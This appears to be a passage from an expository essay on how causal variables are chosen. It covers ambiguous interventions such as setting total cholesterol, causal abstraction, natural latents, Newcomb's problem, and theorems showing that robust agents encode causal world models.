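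Even for a fixed list of physical actions, we need a rule for which action counts as which intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a conversation. Omar has found that A and B are correlated. Sofia says that A causes B, so setting B to 5 won't affect A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until A has its usual distribution, and she takes this as confirmation of her claim.

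Sofia's rule makes her model impossible to refute, and someone who thought that B causes A could protect that model in the same way. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, every causal model that fits the ordinary data also counts as correct about interventions. They then consider four requirements for a better rule:

- If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
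- An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates correlations the graph doesn't allow isn't an intervention.

Each sounds reasonable, but together they lead back to Sofia's rule:

1. Suppose that an action counts as intervention d. By the last requirement, its result is one the graph allows.
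2. The model can then reproduce the result exactly with some intervention b, if necessary by changing every variable.
3. By the first requirement, the action counts as b. By the third, it still counts as d when we add b to the list.
4. By the second, b and d have the same predicted result, so the prediction for d was correct.

No prediction can fail, so at least one requirement must be dropped. One alternative that Jørgensen and colleagues examine drops the second requirement and treats each action as an intervention on a single variable. Another takes into account how complex the actions are.

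If we adopt the single-variable rule and can push only one particle at a time, a model with an arrow from S to T makes false predictions, because a push changes S without preserving the usual relation between S and T. The model with P and Q predicts correctly. If our only tool were a machine that moved both particles so that T stayed fixed, the P and Q model would make the false predictions instead. So we can use interventions to distinguish the two sets only if we assume which actions are available and which variable each one targets. Eberhardt argued in 2013, according to an abstract on Caltech's *causal & statistical inference* page, that in at least one concrete case even exhaustive experiments leave the causal structure undetermined.

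A person choosing between definite physical actions can often ignore this dispute. Suppose an agent has taken both boxes, the opaque box is full, and she considers putting the small box back. If we use the variables ACT and BOX, only ACT changes, whereas if we use ACT and RIGHT, both change because the prediction becomes right. She loses $1,000 on either description. The descriptions lead to different advice only if we define her option as "change ACT and leave the other variable alone", because with ACT and RIGHT that would keep the prediction wrong, which would mean emptying the opaque box. Two equivalent sets can therefore serve CDT equally well, provided that something outside the model determines what her options are.

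### Setting total cholesterol to 200

Coarse variables cause more trouble, because they discard information. Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed the standard example in 2004. Doctors once thought that high cholesterol caused heart attacks, but their tests measured the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. They later found that LDL causes heart attacks and HDL prevents them.

To see why this matters, take a person with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, whose risk of a heart attack is 10%. Suppose that each extra unit of LDL adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk and each extra unit of HDL removes 0.2. (These numbers are only for illustration.) There are many ways to raise the total from 180 to 200:

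| Change | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 50 | 180 | 10% |
| Raise LDL | 150 | 50 | 200 | 12% |
| Raise HDL | 130 | 70 | 200 | 6% |
| Raise both equally | 140 | 60 | 200 | 9% |
| Raise LDL and lower HDL | 170 | 30 | 200 | 18% |

"Set total cholesterol to 200" therefore has no single effect on the heart. Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention like this ambiguous.

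A randomised trial doesn't remove the ambiguity. If two-thirds of the people in the treatment group reached 200 through higher LDL and one-third through higher HDL, their average risk would be 2/3 × 12% + 1/3 × 6% = 10%, and the trial would show no effect of total cholesterol. A different mixture could make it appear harmful or protective. Spirtes notes that nothing in a randomised experiment reveals that the variable is ambiguous. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* adds that the ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error, and concludes that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause in such a study.

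The ambiguity depends on which effects we care about. If LDL and HDL were equally harmful, it wouldn't matter how someone reached a total cholesterol of 200. The ambiguity also depends on the available actions. A doctor whose only drug raises LDL and does nothing else can predict its effect from total cholesterol, as long as she knows how the drug works.

### When a coarse model agrees with a fine one

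Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, propose a test for whether two causal models are consistent descriptions of one system. It uses two functions. The first, τ, turns each fine state into a coarse one, for instance by adding LDL to HDL. The second, ω, matches each permitted intervention on the fine model with an intervention on the coarse model. If X stands for the fine variables and Y for the coarse ones, the coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the fine model if, for every permitted fine intervention i,

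P(τ(X) | i) = P(Y | ω(i))

Intervening on the fine model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as intervening on the coarse model directly. The function ω must also cover every permitted coarse intervention and preserve order, so that if one fine intervention extends another by setting more variables, its coarse counterpart does not set fewer variables than the other's.

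Suppose the coarse model has only total cholesterol and heart attacks, and we match both "LDL 150, HDL 50" and "LDL 130, HDL 70" with "total 200". If the heart attack risk is 12% in the first case and 6% in the second, the model fails, because it can predict only one risk for a total of 200. If everyone's HDL is 50 and we permit only changes to LDL, the model passes. Whether the coarse model is acceptable therefore depends on which interventions we permit.

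Rubenstein and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a 'correct' model", and they give no criterion for choosing between different exact transformations. But their definition of an exact transformation starts from a more detailed model. A realist can accept that this model has many good summaries and still hold that the most detailed model is the true one.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) develops a series of stricter definitions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) explains that exact transformations are arguably too flexible. If we permit no interventions, for example, the test compares only ordinary frequencies, so a model with its arrow reversed can pass. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a less extreme case in which a coarse model passes despite lacking a causal link it should have.

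Beckers and Halpern's main remedy is to derive ω from τ, so that nobody can choose a convenient match between interventions. Setting LDL to 150 has no counterpart in the coarse model, because the total could still be anything from 150 upwards. Setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 corresponds to setting the total to 200. They call a coarse model that passes under this restriction a τ-abstraction. It is a strong τ-abstraction if every intervention on the coarse variables is permitted and corresponds to some permitted intervention on the fine ones.

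Beckers and Halpern's final definition, constructive abstraction, sorts the fine variables into separate clusters and computes each coarse variable from its own cluster. They call it the cleanest version, though they think weaker definitions suit some applications. They conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong τ-abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) offers examples of strong τ-abstractions that aren't constructive.

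Constructive abstraction rules out grue-like mixtures. S and T each depend on both particles, so we can't compute them from separate clusters of positions. But if we start from S and T, the same rule excludes P and Q, because each position depends on both S and T. With these definitions, we can show that one model faithfully summarizes another, but not which model we should start from.

### Variables that different observers share

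Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that people divide up the world in broadly similar ways, which we might not expect if many sets of variables were equally good. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could mean. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem that could help explain this convergence.

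Two observers, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, called a latent, and the two latents may be different. The theorem makes two assumptions about them:

- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
- Each latent fully explains the connection, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value.

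Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions "natural". For example, in a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately natural for two well-separated regions. We can work out the temperature from either region, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about one region from the details of the other.

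Redundancy is sufficient because, once we know the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, yet we can compute Alice's latent from either one. The two results are then independent but must always agree, which is possible only if neither can vary, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each.

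If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information. The particle example lacked this kind of uniqueness. The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias tossed in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often is usually the same in both batches. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side is more common in the other (a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit). Their theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

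However, the theorem assumes a particular way of dividing up the observations, which is part of what Eberhardt and Spirtes dispute. If the observables in the particle example are P and Q, a constant is a natural latent, though a trivial one, because P and Q are already independent. If they are S and T, no natural latent exists, because a constant doesn't explain their correlation and no informative quantity can be computed exactly from S alone and also from T alone. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent once we know the value of something that each of them determines.

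Eberhardt has also worked on finding coarse variables in detailed data. One study analysed winds and sea temperatures over the equatorial Pacific, grouping detailed patterns by how the two were related. This method found El Niño and La Niña without any information about when they had occurred. Grouping temperature patterns without regard to wind did not find them. This suggests that some coarse variables are there to be discovered. But another paper by the same group shows that, under certain conditions, several levels of causal structure can be identified in a single system, so a coarse variable can be a real discovery without belonging to the only correct set.

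Natural latents also clarify what the rival graphs of Newcomb's problem have in common. Let X₁ be the act and X₂ the contents of the opaque box. If the predictor never errs, each determines the other, and "one-boxer or two-boxer" is a natural latent. PREDISPOSITION explains the connection between the act and the contents in the causal decision theorist's graph, and OUTPUT explains it in the graph for functional decision theory (FDT). By the theorem, both variables must determine whether the agent is a one-boxer. The two sides therefore have to agree on this information, but they can still disagree about what causes the act and which variable an agent controls, because the theorem concerns only probabilities.

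### Is one-boxing an ambiguous intervention?

Spirtes doesn't discuss predictors, but we can ask his question about them. Suppose that an agent's program is going to take both boxes, and that a predictor who reads the program is right 99% of the time. There are several ways in which the agent could end up taking one box:

| Change | Chance that the box is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent takes both boxes) | 1% | $11,000 |
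| Someone rewrites the program before the predictor reads it | 99% | $990,000 |
| Someone rewrites the program after the predictor reads it | 1% | $10,000 |
| A fault moves the agent's arm at the last moment | 1% | $10,000 |

This looks like the cholesterol table. The agent one-boxes in each of the last three rows, but one of these changes gains $979,000 and the other two lose $1,000. If all three are permitted interventions and we match each with "set ACT to one-box", a coarse model containing only ACT and BOX fails Rubenstein and colleagues' test.

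A causal decision theorist can reply that the cases differ. LDL is part of total cholesterol, so nobody can set the total without setting its parts. But a program is a cause of the act rather than part of it, and do(ACT = one-box) leaves the act's causes unchanged. Rewriting the program before the predictor reads it is therefore an intervention on a different variable. Only the last row describes an intervention on ACT, and its effect is clear.

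This reply works if ACT is the movement of the agent's arm. It is less convincing if ACT summarises the complete run of the agent's program, as Garrabrant's coarse variable does. The code is part of a complete run, just as LDL is part of total cholesterol. Some runs that end in one-boxing involve different code, and others involve the original code and a fault, so a predictor who read the program would have found different code in the two cases. On this reading, "the agent one-boxes" is ambiguous in Spirtes's sense.

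Doctors resolved the ambiguity about cholesterol by measuring LDL and HDL separately, so a blood test can show which of them a drug changes. We can likewise give the program and the arm separate variables, and both sides will agree about the effect of every change in the table. But the agent is running its program to find out what to do, not choosing between a rewrite and a fault. A causal decision theorist evaluates one-boxing by the last two rows, because the predictor has already read the program. A defender of FDT supposes that the same program has a different output, which is not in the table because no physical change could bring it about.

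## Whether good decisions require a learned causal model

The positions also differ on whether an agent needs to represent causes to do well. An EDT agent does well in Newcomb's problem using two conditional probabilities, and a thermostat does well with even less. But as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, a thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would respond to a cold room by making it colder. To keep succeeding after changes like this, an agent would have to track which mechanism does what.

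*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this idea to the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, object that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator responds to the system's state in a fixed, possibly trivial, way. They prove a stronger result about causes.

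### Agents that cope with many shifts

Richens and Everitt's setting is a causal graph with one variable for the agent's decision, one for its utility and others for the environment. The agent sees some of the environment variables and follows a policy, which gives a decision for each thing it might see. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy:

δ = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

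If the best policy earns $100 on average and the agent's policy earns $97, the regret is $3.

The agent must keep its regret low after a wide range of shifts in its environment. The basic shifts change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing its value or swapping "yes" and "no". The range also includes random mixtures of these shifts, and cases where the agent can't see some of what it usually sees. The agent knows which shift has happened but can't practise in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a certain treatment. She can't try out random decisions on them, so she must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

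The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The environment variables include all their common causes.
- The decision doesn't influence any environment variable that affects the utility.
- No single policy is best for every probability distribution over the environment variables.

For almost all graphs that meet these conditions, the choices of an agent with zero regret determine every arrow and probability among the variables upstream of its utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but never its average. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate model, which may lack some weak arrows, and the limit on its errors grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to find a good policy after any of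 these shifts.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's bets

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent wins $1 if it correctly bets on whether there will be a storm. Storms follow 70% of days with low air pressure and 10% of days with high pressure. An observer who doesn't know these figures can work them out from the agent's bets:

1. If a machine forces the pressure low, the agent bets on a storm.
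2. If a machine prevents storms outright, the agent bets against one.
3. The observer now mixes the two shifts. With probability q, the machine forces the pressure low, and otherwise it prevents a storm. The chance of a storm is 0.7q, so the agent bets on a storm once q exceeds 5/7.
4. When the observer raises q from 0, the bet changes at 5/7. A storm is then exactly as likely as not, so its probability given low pressure must be 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7.

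The observer can do the same with high pressure, but mixing it with a machine that always brings a storm. The bet changes at q = 5/9, so the chance of no storm under high pressure is 90%. The two results show that pressure affects storms. If the observer holds the pressure fixed and moves the barometer's needle, the bet changes at the same point wherever the needle is, so there is no arrow from the needle to the storm.

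On ordinary days, the chance of a storm is 0.1 + 0.6 × the chance of low pressure. An observer who has found the chance of a storm from the agent's bets can therefore calculate the chance of its cause, low pressure.

Regret makes these results less precise. If the agent's regret can be as high as 5 cents, its bet on the first mixture could change anywhere from q = 0.68 to q = 0.75. The observer would then estimate the chance of a storm given low pressure as between 67% and 74%, and could miss an arrow with only a small effect.

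An agent that bets well only under ordinary conditions may just be following the barometer. The theorem therefore applies only to agents that still do well when conditions shift.

An evidential decision theorist can accept the theorem, because the agent knows which shift has happened and can condition on it. A complete list of the chances of a storm after each shift contains the same information as the causal graph, even if the agent never represents it as a graph. The theorem supports the claim that a robust agent needs causal information, but it doesn't show that the agent must rank acts as causal decision theory does.

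### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, and P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n smaller goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ here is a relative failure rate.

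The proof again uses a kind of bet. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The agent succeeds if it turns left and the door then opens at most k times in 100 attempts, or if it turns right and the door then opens more than k times. Its first turn shows which outcome it considers more likely. If the agent switches from right to left as k rises past about 30, the door opens about 30% of the time.

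The estimate of P that an observer can extract from the agent's policy has an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.024 for goals of depth 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals, with an error of at most 0.071 at depth 1,001. But if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its policy may reveal nothing about P.

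Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the extracted model still had a low average error.

This model contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. If each state includes both the air pressure and the needle's position at the same moment, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next are usually consistent with either one causing the other. An agent can therefore plan for any goal in this environment without knowing which causes which, but it may need that knowledge if someone starts interfering with the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

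*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below one half. That limit makes sense because an agent that tossed a coin to choose its first turn could always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choice would reveal nothing.

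*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi 2026) requires low regret only on average across the test goals. It also states the extra assumption needed to read the extracted model causally, that choosing an action has the same effects as intervening to set it. Even then, the model leaves some counterfactuals open. If each of two drugs cures half of all patients, they might cure the same half or opposite halves, and a doctor can choose well between them on average without knowing which. The two-boxer's claim that a particular one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes is also a counterfactual about a single case.

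### Environments that predict the agent

The 2024 theorem doesn't apply to the usual graph of Newcomb's problem. The graph meets the theorem's requirement that the decision not influence the environment, because ACT affects only the payoff. But two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box, so it is the best policy under every shift in the contents, which violates the third assumption. An agent with zero regret would always two-box, and we could learn nothing about the predictor from its choices.

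Richens and Everitt also calculate expected utility by intervening on the decision, as CDT does. By that measure, a one-boxer has a regret of $1,000, even though one-boxers usually end up richer. The theorem can't be evidence for two-boxing, because it assumes CDT's definition of doing well.

We could try to include the predictor by treating the agent's choice of policy as its decision and drawing an arrow from that decision to PREDICTION. The decision would then influence the environment, but the 2024 theorem assumes that it doesn't. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). Their examples include a robot that moves around a factory and uses tools.

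However, a workshop version, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, assumes the observer already knows how the variables directly affected by the decision respond to it. In Newcomb's problem, that means knowing how the prediction responds to the policy, which is what we would want to recover using the theorem.

The 2025 theorem on general agents is limited in a different way, because it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Two agents that act alike in the same state must then face the same probabilities, but a predictor that reads their programs could treat them differently. These theorems therefore leave open what an agent must learn about a predictor that examines its policy.

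### Selection in a causal world

*Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* gives an informal argument that selection favours causal reasoning, but explicitly sets predictors aside. It describes a designer choosing between two programs that behave alike except that one follows CDT in more of its decisions. If a program affects the world only through its outputs, following CDT in those extra decisions should lead to better results on average, so the designer should prefer that program.

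The argument also assumes that the programs have unlimited computing power and that the designer cares only about consequences. The essay concedes that none of these assumptions is realistic. If the program's code is public, for example, others can respond to the code itself, and the program may face problems like Newcomb's in which CDT does badly. The argument therefore doesn't cover agent simulates predictor (ASP), where the predictor responds to the agent's program.

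One commenter objected that judging which decision theory performs better already requires a decision theory. The essay appeals to evolution to avoid this circularity. Even if this works, a program needs only to act as CDT recommends, as the essay acknowledges, and it could do so without reasoning causally.

Selection may also produce rough models instead of a single accurate one. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes human causal thinking as adapted to a complex, open-ended environment. People often rely on incomplete, approximate causal models and build new ones as needed.

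### Starting from the agent's options

Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, start with what a person can do and ask when a causal model is justified. Their example is an author deciding whether to write science fiction or a romance. She has data on each book's sales and its genre, as judged by a bookseller. A causal graph learned from these data might predict that do(GENRE = romance) would increase her sales. But she may be bad at writing romances, or she could write science fiction that tricks the bookseller's algorithm into labelling it a romance. The graph doesn't specify whether either of these actions counts as do(GENRE = romance).

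Johnston and colleagues therefore begin with a "decision model", which gives a probability distribution over consequences for each option. It needs no causal graph and assigns no probabilities to the options themselves. They look for conditions under which an option can be treated as an intervention.

One sufficient condition is that, whatever she does, sales depend on genre in her case the same way they do in the data. Johnston and colleagues show that past observations would then be interchangeable with experimental results, an assumption they consider usually unreasonable. A more plausible condition, called precedent, is that people have already done everything she could do, in every situation she might be in, and that the results are in the data. She doesn't need to know which records match her case.

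Precedent is enough only if the data also show that certain variables are independent given others, and a technical assumption holds. Johnston and colleagues justify that assumption by the principle that separate causal mechanisms don't depend on one another. The argument therefore still relies on some causal assumptions, but its conclusion concerns particular options and variables, not a complete model of the world.

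In Newcomb's problem, the agent has a record of past cases for both options. If she assumes that the contents of the box depend on her act as they did in those cases, her forecast will use evidential decision theory's probabilities, which a causal decision theorist will reject. A decision model can represent either side's forecast, so it doesn't settle which one she should use.

### A model over which variables?

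Richens and Everitt take the list of environment variables as given, and none of the shifts they consider changes it. They also assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* argues that this makes "world model" a misleading name. The theorem shows that someone who has chosen a set of variables can reconstruct causal relations among them from the agent's behaviour. It doesn't show that the agent consults an internal model or divides the world into the same variables. Richens and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their 2025 proof, which finds a model encoded in the agent's policy but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

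An example with two fair coins shows why the choice of variables matters. One observer describes the coins with X and Y, their two results, while another uses X and Z, where Z is whether the coins match. Setting X while leaving Y alone means turning over at most the first coin, but setting X while leaving Z alone means turning over both coins or neither. If an agent bets well after both kinds of change, the first observer can extract a model with no arrow between X and Y, and the second can extract one with no arrow between X and Z. Each model correctly predicts the effects of the interventions its observer has in mind. A realist can prefer the first model because the coins are separate objects, but that reason is independent of the agent's success.

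Even when the variables are fixed, a single causal graph may not be enough. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) questions the common assumption that an environment follows one unchanging causal rule, and proposes a model with several causal graphs, each for different conditions. A realist can regard these graphs together as one larger model, and an agent that moves between those conditions may need that larger model.

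The theorems therefore only partly support the view that there is one true causal model. They show that once someone has chosen suitable variables, an agent that copes with enough interventions on them must have information about the causal arrows between them. But the agent could need that information just as much if several different sets of variables were equally correct.
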